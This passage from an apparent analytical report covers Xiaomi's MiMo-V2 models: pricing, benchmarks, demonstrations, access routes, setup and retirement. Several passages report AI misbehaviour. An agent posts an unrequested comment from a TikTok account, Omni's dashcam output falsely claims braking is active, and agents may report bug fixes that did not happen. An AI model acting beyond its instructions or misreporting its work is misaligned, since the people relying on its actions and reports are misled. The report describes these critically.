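The cost of a job also varies between runs of the same model. Smékal ran Kimi K3 2,700 times on five real coding problems, varying how the problems were described and using three levels of reasoning. The average run cost 12 cents at the lowest level of reasoning and 56 cents at the highest. Cutting a full description down to a short user story raised the cost by about 30%, because the agent had to work out what was missing. Identical runs typically differed from the average by a factor of about 1.3 in either direction. Smékal cites an earlier study of eight models that found differences of up to 30 times.

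These results come from one model and five problems, nearly all of which it solved. With MiMo-V2-Pro, developers also had to pay for failed attempts. If an agent can keep trying until it succeeds, the average cost of a finished task is

(price of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate.

Suppose Opus succeeds in 75% of its attempts at the example job. If automated tests check the result for free, Opus costs $4.30 ÷ 0.75 = $5.73 per finished job. MiMo would be cheaper even if it succeeded only 15% of the time.

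If a programmer has to spend ten minutes reviewing each attempt, at a cost of $10, Opus costs $14.30 ÷ 0.75 = $19.07 per finished task, and MiMo has to succeed at least 57% of the time to match it. The difference in API prices hardly matters once a person has to check the work. A cheap model is most attractive where software can check whether the job is done.

Retrying doesn't help with a task that is beyond the model. On ClawEval, MiMo-V2-Pro failed nearly a quarter of the tasks on all three attempts. A developer would eventually have to stop retrying such tasks and pay for a better model as well.

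The simplest way to compare costs is to run a few real tasks on each model and divide each model's total bill by its number of acceptable results. In Smékal's study, even a single 11-cent trial of a new task cut the typical error in predicting its cost at other settings from 161% to 36%.

### Chinese rivals in March 2026

MiMo-V2-Pro was priced in the upper half of the range for Chinese models. VentureBeat listed most of its main competitors but left out DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs* gives the prices of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an experimental model released the previous autumn.

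| Model | Developer | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | DeepSeek | $0.28 | $0.42 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | $0.60 | $3.00 |
| **MiMo-V2-Pro, up to 256K** | **Xiaomi** | **$1.00** | **$3.00** |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu | $1.00 | $3.20 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | $1.20 | $6.00 |

DeepSeek charged $0.028 per million cached tokens, so the example job would have cost about 17 cents on its model. MiMo-V2-Pro was nearly five times as expensive, and Opus was more expensive than MiMo by roughly the same multiple. MiMo was stronger than DeepSeek's model and accepted eight times as much text, but a developer whose tasks DeepSeek could handle had no financial reason to switch.

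Xiaomi's own MiMo-V2-Flash was cheaper still. In May, Xiaomi listed it at $0.10 for input, $0.30 for output and $0.01 for cached input, so the job would cost 7 cents. In LayerLens' tests, the two Xiaomi models did almost equally well at following instructions and writing database queries, so paying twelve times as much for Pro made sense only for harder work.

Some American models also undercut MiMo-V2-Pro. VentureBeat's table lists xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast at $0.20 for input and $0.50 for output, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash at $0.50 and $3.

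### Xiaomi's price cut in May

MiMo-V2-Pro kept its launch prices until at least May 22, when Xiaomi was charging the same for its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro. By then, the competition had become much cheaper. DeepSeek launched V4-Pro in April at $1.74 for input and $3.48 for output, according to Willison, and cut those prices by 75% on May 22.

Five days later, Xiaomi reduced the prices of its MiMo-V2.5 models to DeepSeek's level, as reported in Caixin's *Xiaomi Slashes AI Model API Prices by 99% to Match DeepSeek* (2026). It also abolished the surcharge above 256K. The widely quoted 99% applied only to cached input in very long prompts:

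| MiMo-V2.5-Pro, per million tokens | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input, above 256K | $0.40 | $0.0036 | 99.1% |
| Cached input, up to 256K | $0.20 | $0.0036 | 98.2% |
| Output, above 256K | $6.00 | $0.87 | 85.5% |
| New input, above 256K | $2.00 | $0.435 | 78.3% |
| Output, up to 256K | $3.00 | $0.87 | 71.0% |
| New input, up to 256K | $1.00 | $0.435 | 56.5% |

For the example job, the new prices meant a saving of 74%, from 84 cents to 21.

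Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5 Series Price Adjustment Announcement* (2026) attributed the cut to better engineering, including the rebuilt cache that no longer stores the full history for local attention layers. This is a good reason to charge less for cached input, but it doesn't explain why the new prices matched DeepSeek's. Competition probably determined the exact figures. A month earlier, Luo Fuli had warned against blind price wars, according to an AI-generated summary on Caixin's site.

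The announcement covers only the V2.5 models, so MiMo-V2-Pro apparently never became cheaper. From June 1, Xiaomi sent requests for MiMo-V2-Pro to MiMo-V2.5-Pro and charged the newer model's prices, according to Xiaomi's *Model Deprecation*. Those prices were lower, so developers who hadn't switched models paid less. Xiaomi retired the old name on June 30.

### Current prices

Xiaomi has kept the May prices for its current flagship, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, although Anthropic's newer models are also cheaper than their predecessors of the same class. The MiMo prices below are from Xiaomi's *API Pricing* (2026), in the version dated November 18, and the last column gives the cost of the example job:

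| Model | Input | Output | Cache read | Cache write | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | $0.435 | $0.87 | $0.0036 | Temporarily free | $0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 | $2.50 | $1.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 | $5.00 | $3.12 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $5.92 |

Opus now costs nearly 15 times as much as Xiaomi's flagship for this job, up from five times in March. Xiaomi still describes its free cache writes as a limited-time offer, eight months after introducing them. It charges half the normal price for batch work that can wait and ten times the normal price for a faster version called UltraSpeed. OpenRouter lists MiMo-V2.6-Pro at $0.3263 for input and $0.6525 for output, 25% below Xiaomi's own prices.

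Cache misses matter more on MiMo-V2.6-Pro than they did on MiMo-V2-Pro, because a new input token now costs about 120 times as much as a cached one, up from five times. In the example job, the 1.6 million cached tokens now cost less than a cent in total, and the 400,000 new ones account for four-fifths of the bill.

Artificial Analysis now reports an average cost per task instead of a total for the index, and its figure for MiMo-V2.6-Pro is $0.13. That can't be compared with the $348 from March because the tests have changed. The newer model used 140 million output tokens, nearly twice as many as MiMo-V2-Pro, though harder tests may explain some of the increase.

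Most of Xiaomi's Chinese rivals have raised their prices. DeepSeek (2026) introduced new prices on August 16, with off-peak rates at half the peak rates. Its *Models & Pricing* lists cached input for V4-Pro at $0.022 off-peak and $0.044 at peak times, six and twelve times what Xiaomi charges. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2 for input and $10 for output in late October, the same as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, according to *Precios API modelos chinos IA 2026* (Blanco, 2026). *中国大模型，不想只卖API了* (李, 2026) reports that Zhipu has raised its API prices three times this year and that MiniMax has doubled its own.

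Rising costs don't explain Zhipu's price increases. By 李's account, the company's cost of processing a token fell by about 80% in the first half of the year, while its API business went from a small gross loss a year earlier to a margin of 24.6%. Usage also kept growing, so customers were evidently willing to pay more.

American companies were cutting prices during the same period. 虎嗅网's *中国AI涨价美国降价* (2026) reports that on August 21 OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 Sol's input price from $5 to $4 and its output price from $30 to $20, initially for three months. Google set Gemini 3.7 Flash's price at half that of the previous version, and Anthropic cancelled a planned 50% increase for Claude Sonnet 5. Chinese models are therefore no longer reliably cheap, although Xiaomi's still are.

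## Assessing MiMo-V2-Omni and MiMo-V2-TTS

Most of the evidence about the quality of MiMo-V2-Omni and MiMo-V2-TTS comes from Xiaomi's own scores and demonstrations. Omni takes in text, images, video and audio, and TTS is a speech model. Outsiders have tested Omni on text, but apparently nobody outside Xiaomi has published a test of how it handles images, video or audio, or any test of TTS.

### What Omni accepts and what it costs

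Omni produces only text, so it can't generate speech or images. It can operate software by writing tool calls, which are structured commands that an agent framework carries out. Its context window is 256K tokens, a quarter of Pro's. Xiaomi charged $0.40 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. At those prices, the 40-step bug fix from the pricing example costs $0.88 without caching, compared with $2.12 on Pro.

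Pictures and sound also take up space in the context window. According to Xiaomi, Omni can process more than ten hours of continuous audio. Ten hours (36,000 seconds) fits in its 262,144-token window only if Omni uses at most 7.3 tokens per second. That is about twice what a transcript of ordinary speech would take, which leaves some tokens to represent tone of voice and background noise.

Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Omni* lists only text and images as inputs for the launch version and adds speech and video for an update dated March 27. The launch listing was probably incomplete, since Xiaomi's release log includes speech from March 18.

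### How Omni connects seeing to acting

Omni has separate encoders for images, video and audio. These networks convert each input into lists of numbers that one shared language model can process like tokens. The model therefore processes a screenshot and the user's instruction through the same layers, and its next output can be a command to click a particular button.

The alternative is to have one model describe the screen in words and another act on the description. If the description leaves out a greyed-out button, the second model has no information about it. A single model avoids this loss because it works from the screen directly.

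Xiaomi has not disclosed Omni's size or the details of its encoders. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5* describes the closest published design, that of Omni's successor. That model adds a vision encoder with 729 million parameters and an audio encoder with 261 million to the language model from MiMo-V2-Flash. The encoders make up about 0.3% of the model's 310 billion parameters, so nearly all of the reasoning about a picture happens in the language model.

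Xiaomi first trained MiMo-V2.5 on text. It then briefly trained the small networks that connect the encoders to the language model, before training the whole system on images, video and sound. The last stages were fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on agent tasks.

If Xiaomi trained Omni in the same order, starting with text, the model had no scenes to learn from at first. Xiaomi's launch claim that Omni learns what is in a scene, what will happen next and what to do about it "from the very first training step" would then be exaggerated.

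### Omni's week as Healer Alpha

Omni also had an anonymous test, under the name Healer Alpha. OpenRouter's *Healer Alpha* (2026) gives its release date as March 11, the same as Hunter Alpha's, and describes a free model with "vision, hearing, reasoning, and action capabilities". OpenRouter later added a notice calling the model an early testing version of MiMo-V2-Omni.

The listing carried the same logging notice as Hunter Alpha's. Because the model accepted images and audio, the logged prompts could include screenshots of a user's desktop or recordings of colleagues who did not know about OpenRouter.

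There is little evidence of how users received MiMo-V2-Omni. BestHub's *Xiaomi’s MiMo‑V2‑Omni*, a summary of a Xiaomi post, says usage quickly reached the platform's "top tier" but gives no figures. NC Bench, a site that tests models' fiction for clichés and other bad habits, gave Healer Alpha 79% on the part of its test with detailed writing rules. That part doesn't involve pictures or sound.

After the launch, Omni ranked fifth for coding on OpenRouter with 294 billion tokens, according to Digital Applied, whose other figures for Xiaomi were unreliable. If this figure is right, many developers were using Omni as a cheap coding model.

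### A shopping trip, step by step

Xiaomi demonstrated Omni with OpenClaw by asking it to buy a phone. The instruction came from a supposed student who liked travel photography and couldn't decide between three Xiaomi 17 models. Omni was to look for advice on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, then order from the online retailer JD.com and try to get a better price. By Xiaomi's account, it did the following:

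1. It read more than a dozen posts on Xiaohongshu and chose a phone.
2. It switched to JD.com and compared several sellers' prices.
3. It opened a chat with customer service and bargained.
4. It put the phone in the cart and went through the checkout.

At each step, OpenClaw showed Omni the current screen, Omni chose an action, and OpenClaw carried it out. Omni also had to keep track of several tabs and recover when the sites' bot defenses interrupted it, all without human help, according to Xiaomi.

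This is good evidence that Omni could finish such a job once, which is impressive for a task that can go wrong in so many ways. But it is very little evidence of how often Omni would succeed. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, a team that records five attempts has an 83% chance of getting at least one success to publish. Xiaomi didn't disclose the number of attempts, the time or the cost. It also didn't say which phone Omni chose or whether the bargaining lowered the price.

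In another demonstration, Xiaomi told Omni to make a 15-second video about itself and upload it to TikTok. Omni did so, then liked its own post and added a comment introducing itself, neither of which was in the instruction Xiaomi published. Xiaomi presented these extra actions as part of the success, but a company might object to an agent posting comments from its account without being asked.

### Checking the dashcam output

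Xiaomi published Omni's full answer for a third demonstration, so readers can check more of it. Xiaomi gave Omni dashcam footage of a drive through a coastal town and asked it to act as the visual system of a self-driving car. Omni listed 19 timestamped hazards over about six and a half minutes. Many are specific, such as a silver SUV joining the road at 0:22 and a woman with a stroller at a street corner at 4:51.

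The list can't show which hazards Omni missed, and those matter most in a car. Identifying them would require a second list, made by people who had watched the footage closely.

Omni also made false statements. At 4:13 it wrote "System braking is active", although it was processing a recording and could not brake the car. At 4:51 it wrote that the woman's stroller increased the required stopping distance, but that distance depends on the car and the road.

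The Decoder wrote that Omni flagged the hazards in real time, but real-time flagging was only what the instruction asked for. On the same page, Xiaomi says the model "processes clips" and names live video as a future goal. Xiaomi gives no figure for the delay between a hazard appearing in a clip and the model reporting it.

Xiaomi says Omni summarized a seven-hour podcast by processing the uncut recording in one pass, yet its answer begins "Based on the interview transcript". The phrase may just come from training, but readers can't tell from the summary whether Omni worked from sound or text.

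### Omni's scores against its rivals

Xiaomi published most of Omni's scores as images, so the numbers come from several secondary sources. The Decoder gives Omni's results on MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images, and on the agent benchmarks. *Xiaomi releases MiMo-V2-Pro, MiMo-V2-Omni and MiMo-V2-TTS* (Van Weelie, 2026) adds an audio score and one for predicting events in video. Codesota's *MiMo-V2-Omni* gives the coding score.

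| Benchmark | What it tests | Omni | Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | Images | 76.8 | Text only | 73.9 | Not given |
| MMAU-Pro | Audio | 69.4 | Text only | Not given | Not given |
| FutureOmni | Predicting events in video | 66.7 | Text only | Not given | Not given |
| PinchBench | Errands in OpenClaw | 81.2 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 77.0 |
| ClawEval | Harder agent tasks | 54.8 | 61.5 | 66.3 | 50.0 or 59.6 |
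| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing Python code | 74.8 | 78.0 | 80.8 | Not given |

Xiaomi says Omni beats Google's Gemini 3 Pro at understanding audio and comes close to Gemini 3 on images. On video, The Decoder puts Omni behind Gemini 3 Pro, while van Weelie puts it ahead. Both could be right, since Xiaomi used two video benchmarks. But Xiaomi claimed no lead over Gemini on video in its own text, and it would probably have mentioned a clear one.

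Omni's ClawEval score fell between the two scores reported for GPT-5.2. Omni beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on MM-BrowserComp, a test of finding information on the web.

Xiaomi concluded that Omni "pays no tax" for handling pictures and sound, meaning that this ability doesn't make it worse at other work. Omni scores lower than Pro on ClawEval and SWE-bench Verified, but this doesn't refute the claim, because the two models may differ in size and training. A fair test would compare versions of the same model trained with and without pictures and sound, and Xiaomi published no such comparison.

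### The 0.2-point lead on PinchBench

Omni leads Pro on PinchBench by about a twentieth of one task, which is too little to show that it is the better model. A score of 0.90 for Omni and 0.85 for Pro on a single PDF summary would account for the whole gap.

A stronger model also has few chances to outscore a weaker one on simple tasks. Pro's 6.7-point lead on the harder ClawEval is better evidence of how the models compare on difficult agent work.

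LLM Stats' *PinchBench* nevertheless ranks Omni first. It covers only three models and leaves out Opus 4.6, which scored higher than Omni in Xiaomi's comparison.

### Independent results

LayerLens ran Omni on the same text benchmarks as Pro. Omni scored higher on Terminal-Bench, 48.8% to 42.5%, and LayerLens concluded that multimodal training appears to improve general reasoning. But the gap is probably only five tasks out of 80, which could easily be chance.

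On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, Omni solved 27 of 30 problems and Pro solved 24. In LayerLens's problem-by-problem comparison, both models solved 23 problems and neither solved two. Omni solved four of the remaining five, and Pro solved one. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen three times in eight.

Omni and Pro tied on AIME 2026 at 90%. Pro scored one or two points higher on exam questions and was slightly better at following instructions. LayerLens' results suggest that Omni was about as capable as Pro on text tasks of moderate length.

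Artificial Analysis later estimated that Omni would score 24 on a newer version of its Intelligence Index, twice the median for comparable models. The March 27 update scored 25, so the update apparently changed little. These scores can't be compared with Pro's 49, which came from the March version of the index.

### How MiMo-V2-TTS turns text into speech

MiMo-V2-TTS works much like a language model, but it predicts pieces of sound. An audio tokenizer converts recorded speech into numbered codes, so the model can learn which codes go with which words. To generate speech, the model takes the text and any style instructions, then predicts the codes for one short slice of sound at a time. A decoder turns the codes back into audio.

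Each code refers to an entry in a codebook, a fixed list of learned sound patterns. MiMo-V2-TTS uses several codebooks for every slice of audio. Xiaomi doesn't say how many there are or how many entries each has. If there were eight with 1,024 entries each, the model would store only 8,192 patterns but could combine them in about 10²⁴ ways, enough to capture small differences in a voice.

Xiaomi says it trained the model on over 100 million hours of speech, but its developer documentation gives the figure as "hundreds of millions" of hours. The lower figure is safer because it also appears in the release log, and the higher one may be a loose translation from Chinese. Xiaomi doesn't explain on either page where the recordings came from or whether the speakers agreed to their use.

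After this stage, Xiaomi fine-tuned the model on a small set of high-quality examples. It then used reinforcement learning to improve rhythm, pronunciation, sound quality and tone, and to make copied voices sound more like the originals.

### Controlling style and emotion

MiMo-V2-TTS accepts a description in ordinary language, such as "sleepy, just woke up, slightly hoarse", whereas many speech systems offer a list of emotions to choose from. According to Xiaomi's *speech synthesis* guide, developers put the description in a style tag before the text and can add more tags inside the text for finer control.

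The model can cough, sigh, laugh, hesitate and change mood mid-sentence. It treats capital letters as emphasis and repeated characters as rhythm or strong feeling. Without instructions, it infers a tone from the text. It also sings and speaks several Chinese dialects, but Xiaomi had not yet added languages other than Chinese and English.

Xiaomi published recordings but no test scores. It says that "angry but trying to stay calm" sounds "measurably different" from plain anger, but gives no measurement. Xiaomi chose the recordings, as it did the shopping demonstration, so listeners don't hear the failures.

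The nearest evidence concerns MiMo-Audio-7B, an older Xiaomi model whose codebook design MiMo-V2-TTS uses. *MOSS-VoiceGenerator* (2026) lists its results on InstructTTSEval, a test of following style instructions. Averaged over the test's three tasks, the scores are:

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro speech model | 80.3 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3-TTS-VD | 76.4 | 81.5 |
| MiMo-Audio-7B | 72.6 | 70.5 |
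| GPT-4o-mini-TTS | 68.5 | 51.1 |

The MiMo scores come from Xiaomi's own technical report. The comparison isn't quite even, because the Google and OpenAI models could only adjust fixed voices, while the others could create new ones. MiMo-V2-TTS may be much better than its predecessor, but *MINT-Bench* (2026), a speech benchmark published a month after the launch, also tested the older model.

### Few visible safeguards against imitation

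Xiaomi's release log lists voice cloning, the imitation of a particular person's voice, among MiMo-V2-TTS's abilities. A convincing clone can help a fraudster pose as a relative or employer. The coughs and hesitations that make speech pleasant also make a fake call more believable.

The launch pages mention no check for the speaker's consent, no watermark (a hidden signal that identifies audio as synthetic) and no block on imitating public figures. Xiaomi may have had unadvertised filters or rules in its terms of use. But rules alone would do little to stop a criminal, and the model was free for a limited time.

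Xiaomi made voice cloning more prominent in the next series. The *speech synthesis v2.5* guide describes "replication of arbitrary voices based on audio samples". A company that clones a voice should get the speaker's written consent and tell listeners that the voice is synthetic.

### Choosing between Pro and Omni

Jobs involving images, video or sound needed Omni, because Pro accepted only text. Pro was the only option for prompts longer than 256K tokens, but it did so badly on very long inputs that splitting the text was usually better.

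For ordinary text jobs, the earlier formula for the cost of a finished task gives a break-even point. If the ClawEval scores are success rates and checking costs c dollars per attempt, the two models cost the same for the bug fix without caching when

(0.88 + c) ÷ 0.548 = (2.12 + c) ÷ 0.615, so c ≈ $9.

It made sense to use Omni for jobs that software could check, where it cost less than half as much as Pro, and to use Pro for difficult text or coding work that took a person more than about $9 worth of time to review. LayerLens' results make Pro's advantage uncertain, so a team with many such difficult jobs should have tried both.

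### How MiMo-V2.5 and V2.6 merged the two roles

Xiaomi closed much of the gap five weeks later with MiMo-V2.5, which had a context window of a million tokens. Xiaomi said it was better than V2-Omni at perception and better than V2-Pro at agent work, at about half of V2-Pro's API cost, and reported a score of 62.3 on the general part of ClawEval.

The larger MiMo-V2.5-Pro still accepted only text, so developers had to choose between the strongest agent and one that could process images. Xiaomi removed the need to choose with the V2.6 series in September. According to TechNode, the series' Pro and Flash models are both natively multimodal, and the switch gave V2.5-Pro users access to multimodal understanding.

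Merging the roles didn't make the Pro model the best at perception. In *EvaOmni* (2026), an outside test of reasoning about video with sound, MiMo-V2.5 answered 56.8% of the questions correctly, V2.6-Flash 53.6% and V2.6-Pro 51.8%. *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (2026) tested how well models grasp what a speaker wants. MiMo-V2.5 and V2.6-Pro both scored about 50, and V2.6-Flash scored 47.6. A team that mainly needs to analyze recordings has reason to test Flash before paying more for Pro.

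## Getting access to the models through tools and products

Nobody outside Xiaomi could download MiMo-V2-Pro, so people could use it only through services that Xiaomi or its partners ran. In March 2026, many of these services offered the model, several for free. By July, Xiaomi had withdrawn it from its API.

### Routes open in March 2026

| Route | Models | What a user needed | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
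| Xiaomi's API | Pro, Omni, TTS | A Xiaomi account and prepaid credit (TTS was free) | Building a product |
| OpenRouter | Pro, Omni | An OpenRouter key | Comparing MiMo with other developers' models |
| MiMo Studio | Pro, Omni | A web browser | Trying a few prompts by hand |
| OpenClaw, OpenCode, Kilo Code, Cline | Pro, Omni | The tool itself, plus an OpenRouter key for OpenClaw | Free trials on real agent work |

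Using Xiaomi's own API meant that the fewest companies handled a team's data. OpenRouter added one more company, but developers there could switch from MiMo to a rival by changing the model name. MiMo Studio required no programming, but chatting on a website was a poor guide to how the model would behave in a developer's own tools. Xiaomi warns in its FAQ that it has no official standalone MiMo app and that unofficial downloads are a security risk. That warning may be out of date, since TechNode reported a desktop client among the additions in September.

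The free week covered only calls made through the partner tools. In OpenCode, Kilo Code and Cline, users picked the MiMo entry marked "FREE" from the tool's list of models. Xiaomi named Blackbox, another coding agent, as the fifth partner on its main launch page, but described it as "in Final Testing and Coming Soon" in the instructions for the offer. When Xiaomi extended the offer to April 2, it listed Blackbox among the tools where the trial had been popular, so Blackbox had probably joined by then.

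Xiaomi ran a second free trial from April 8 to April 22 through Hermes Agent, an open-source framework that remembers earlier sessions. On April 23, MiMo-V2.5-Pro replaced V2-Pro as the flagship. V2-Pro had been the flagship for 36 days and was free in at least one tool for about 28 of them.

Between the two trials, on April 3, Xiaomi introduced a subscription called the Token Plan. The cheapest tier cost $6 a month for 60 million credits, and each V2-Pro token used two credits, or four in requests above 256K tokens. Xiaomi estimated that these credits would cover about 120 "medium to complex tasks", but based the estimate on Omni, which used one credit per token. The 40-step bug fix from the pricing example would use about 4.1 million credits on Pro if cached tokens counted in full, so this tier would cover about 15 such jobs a month.

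### Which products received the models

| Product | Status of the V2 models | Date |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo Studio | Released, with Pro and Omni | March 19 |
| OpenClaw, OpenCode, Kilo Code, Cline | Released, with Pro and Omni | March 18 or 19 |
| MiMo Claw, WPS Lingxi, miclaw, Xiaomi Browser | Reported as live with Pro | Probably March 19 |
| Blackbox | Announced at launch while still in testing | Probably live by the end of March |
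| Hermes Agent | Released, with Pro, Omni and Flash | April 8 |
| Cars and home appliances | No confirmed release | |
| Robots | A stated goal | |

According to an article on the Chinese portal Sina, V2-Pro went live at the same time in Xiaomi Browser, WPS Lingxi (an assistant for the WPS office suite), miclaw (an agent on Xiaomi phones) and MiMo Claw. The evidence for the first three is thin, since it comes from this one article. The article calls miclaw "the lobster", which is Chinese users' nickname for OpenClaw.

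The article is dated July 15, two weeks after V2-Pro left the API, yet it presents the March launch as news. It is most likely a republished article from launch week, which would put the four releases on or around March 19. "Live" could also mean a test with a limited number of users, particularly for an agent that can operate someone's phone.

Xiaomi promotes MiMo as part of a plan to connect its phones, cars and home appliances, but there is no good evidence that the V2 models reached a car or an appliance. The dashcam demonstration used recorded clips. According to heise online's *Xiaomi's new AI model*, Xiaomi hoped Omni would eventually control physical systems such as robots.

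### Connecting OpenClaw to MiMo-V2-Pro

Suppose a developer in April 2026 wanted OpenClaw to find out why a test was failing, with V2-Pro doing the work through Xiaomi's API. The setup guides from Xiaomi and OpenClaw cover most of the settings:

1. Create a key in Xiaomi's console and add a small amount of money. The prepaid balance works as a spending cap, because requests fail once it runs out. Five dollars would pay for almost six runs of the bug fix. The platform also offers balance alerts, according to Xiaomi's *Feature Updates*.
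2. Choose the endpoint. Xiaomi has one that accepts requests in OpenAI's format and one for Anthropic's format, which tools such as Claude Code use. OpenClaw's built-in connection uses the OpenAI format, and the command "openclaw onboard --auth-choice xiaomi-api-key" sets it up.
3. Select the model. OpenClaw's default is MiMo-V2-Flash, so a developer who stopped after the previous step would be testing the wrong one. The command "openclaw models set xiaomi/mimo-v2-pro" switches to Pro.
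4. Lower the context limit from OpenClaw's 1,048,576 tokens to about 128,000. Agent frameworks generally use this number to decide when to shorten the history, and V2-Pro did badly on longer inputs. The lower limit also keeps requests out of the more expensive price tier.
5. Leave the output limit at OpenClaw's 32,000 tokens. Xiaomi's own default is 131,072, which lets a confused model write for much longer at the developer's expense. Hidden reasoning counts towards the limit.
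6. Leave the tool-choice setting on "auto", so that the model decides when to use a tool. Some APIs let developers force a particular tool, but Xiaomi removes any other value and treats the request as "auto".
7. Correct the prices. OpenClaw's sample configuration sets them all to zero, so any estimate based on them would show that the agent had cost nothing. Xiaomi's usage page has the real token counts.
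8. Give the agent a copy of the project and ask it to run the test and explain the failure without editing anything. If the explanation is right, let it attempt the fix and run the test again.

Developers who write their own agent also have to send the model's earlier reasoning back with each step. Xiaomi returns this reasoning in a separate field and recommends keeping all of it for the best results. A program that saves only the visible answers would therefore get worse results than the model can produce.

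Xiaomi also strongly recommends a system prompt that identifies the model as MiMo and gives its knowledge cutoff as December 2024. Hunter Alpha had given Reuters a cutoff of May 2025. The sample prompt gives the current date as December 16, 2025, the day V2-Flash came out, so Xiaomi probably wrote it for that model. Anyone who copied it unchanged would have given their agent the wrong current date.

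Token Plan subscribers needed a different setup. According to OpenClaw, their keys start with "tp-" and work with a regional address shown on the subscription page. Xiaomi has since updated its OpenClaw instructions for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and now tells developers to give the connection its own name, such as "xiaomi-coding", to avoid clashing with OpenClaw's built-in one.

### How failures show themselves

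Many failures produce an error code or a "finish reason", a label that explains why the model stopped writing. Some of Xiaomi's are easy to misread:

| Sign | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Error 402 | The prepaid balance has run out | Add money, since retrying won't help |
| Error 403 | Xiaomi doesn't serve the region, or has restricted the key | Check the region, then create a new key |
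| Error 404 | The model or endpoint can't accept images | Use Omni for screenshots |
| Error 421 | Xiaomi's content filter blocked the request | Find the text that triggered it |
| Error 429 | Too many requests, or no Token Plan credits left | Wait once, then check the credits |
| "length" | The answer reached the output limit | Raise the limit or split the task |
| "repetition_truncation" | The model was repeating itself | Restart from an earlier step |

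Sending V2-Pro a screenshot produced error 404, which normally means that an address doesn't exist, so a developer might waste time checking the model's name. Error 429 could mean either a rate limit or an empty subscription. Waiting a minute fixes only the rate limit, so an agent that retries automatically can keep failing if the subscription is empty. Xiaomi allowed 100 requests and 10 million tokens a minute, so agents with prompts averaging 50,000 tokens would reach the request limit after using about half their tokens.

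A common problem with OpenClaw is that it can't find the key when it runs in the background and the developer has entered the key only in a terminal window. The MiMo models may then be missing from its list.

Other failures produce no error. Xiaomi warns that the model may write a tool command in an invalid format or invent a setting the tool doesn't have, so a program should check every command before running it. An agent may also report that it has fixed a bug when it hasn't, so the developer should rely on the test result instead of the agent's summary.

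### Luo Fuli's promise of open weights

Luo Fuli promised to release the weights once the models were stable enough, but she gave no date and didn't define "stable", so only Xiaomi could decide when that was.

On April 28, 41 days after launching MiMo-V2-Pro, Xiaomi released the weights of the next series, MiMo-V2.5-Pro and MiMo-V2.5, under the MIT license, which allows commercial use and further training. The release included the base versions, from before the models were trained to act as assistants. Xiaomi wrote that the series had become more stable during its public beta and had "reached the standard for release", which seems to address Luo's condition.

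Xiaomi apparently never released the weights of V2-Pro itself. The *MiMo-V2.6* collection page shows that in September, Xiaomi had Hugging Face collections for V2-Flash, V2.5 and V2.6 but none for V2-Pro or V2-Omni.

Luo had promised only a variant, and V2.5-Pro is a reasonable candidate because it is close to V2-Pro in size and design. V2.5 similarly gave people an open model that could process images, video and sound. For speech, Xiaomi released the weights of a recognition model but offered the V2.5 versions of TTS only through its API, so if Luo's promise covered all three launch models, Xiaomi has only partly kept it.

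Xiaomi also shortened the wait for model weights. It published the V2.5 weights five days after opening the public beta, and the V2.6 weights on September 22, the day it launched the series. Franzen reported that V2.6-Pro is also under the MIT license, and noted that downloading it suits companies that can't send data to servers in China.

Few companies have machines large enough to run these models, but those that do can use chips other than Nvidia's. Xiaomi said that Amazon, AMD and five Chinese chipmakers had adapted V2.5-Pro to their hardware by the day it released the weights. The V2.6-Pro download may need less memory because Xiaomi probably stored two parameters in each byte. That would explain why Hugging Face labels it "524B", about half its real number of parameters.

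### How long each version lasted

Xiaomi retires a model in two stages. It first sends requests for the old name to a newer model, which it charges for at the newer model's prices. It later switches the old name off, and requests that still use it return an error. The retirement dates below are in Beijing time and come from Xiaomi. The release dates are those in its changelog for developers, although Xiaomi put the March launch on the 19th when it extended the free trial:

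| Model | Released | Requests go to the successor | Name stops working | Days in service | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | December 16, 2025 | June 18, 2026 | June 30 | 184 | Yes |
| **MiMo-V2-Pro** | **March 18, 2026** | **June 1** | **June 30** | **75** | **No** |
| MiMo-V2-Omni | March 18 | June 1 | June 30 | 75 | No |
| MiMo-V2-TTS | March 18 | June 27 | June 30 | 101 | No |
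| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | April 23 | October 14 | October 21 | 174 | Yes |
| MiMo-V2.5 | April 23 | October 14 | October 21 | 174 | Yes |

"Days in service" runs from the release until Xiaomi began sending the model's requests to another model. V2-Pro lasted 75 days, less than half as long as the models before and after it. A team that spent March testing it and April building a product around it would have had about a month of use before Xiaomi replaced it.

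V2.5-Pro and V2.5 stopped working at 10 a.m. on October 21, as TechNode also reported. Xiaomi's notice gives two times for the switch a week earlier, 10:00 and 18:00 Beijing time. Beijing is eight hours ahead of UTC, so the mismatch may be a conversion error. The uncertainty would matter to anyone comparing results from before and after the switch.

### What changed behind the old names

Automatic replacement keeps software running but may change how it behaves. Xiaomi described the settings for V2-Pro and V2.5-Pro as fully compatible, but says in its developer documentation that V2.5-Pro ignores the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, which is the default. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. On June 1, a team that had set V2-Pro to a low temperature for consistent results would have been switched to the standard 1.0 without an error message.

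V2-Flash users who relied on the defaults faced larger changes. According to Xiaomi's *模型下线* (2026), the June 12 version of the retirement notice, the switch to V2.5 turned reasoning on, raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 and halved the output limit to 32,768 tokens. Reasoning counts toward that limit, so a long answer that used to finish could now stop before the end.

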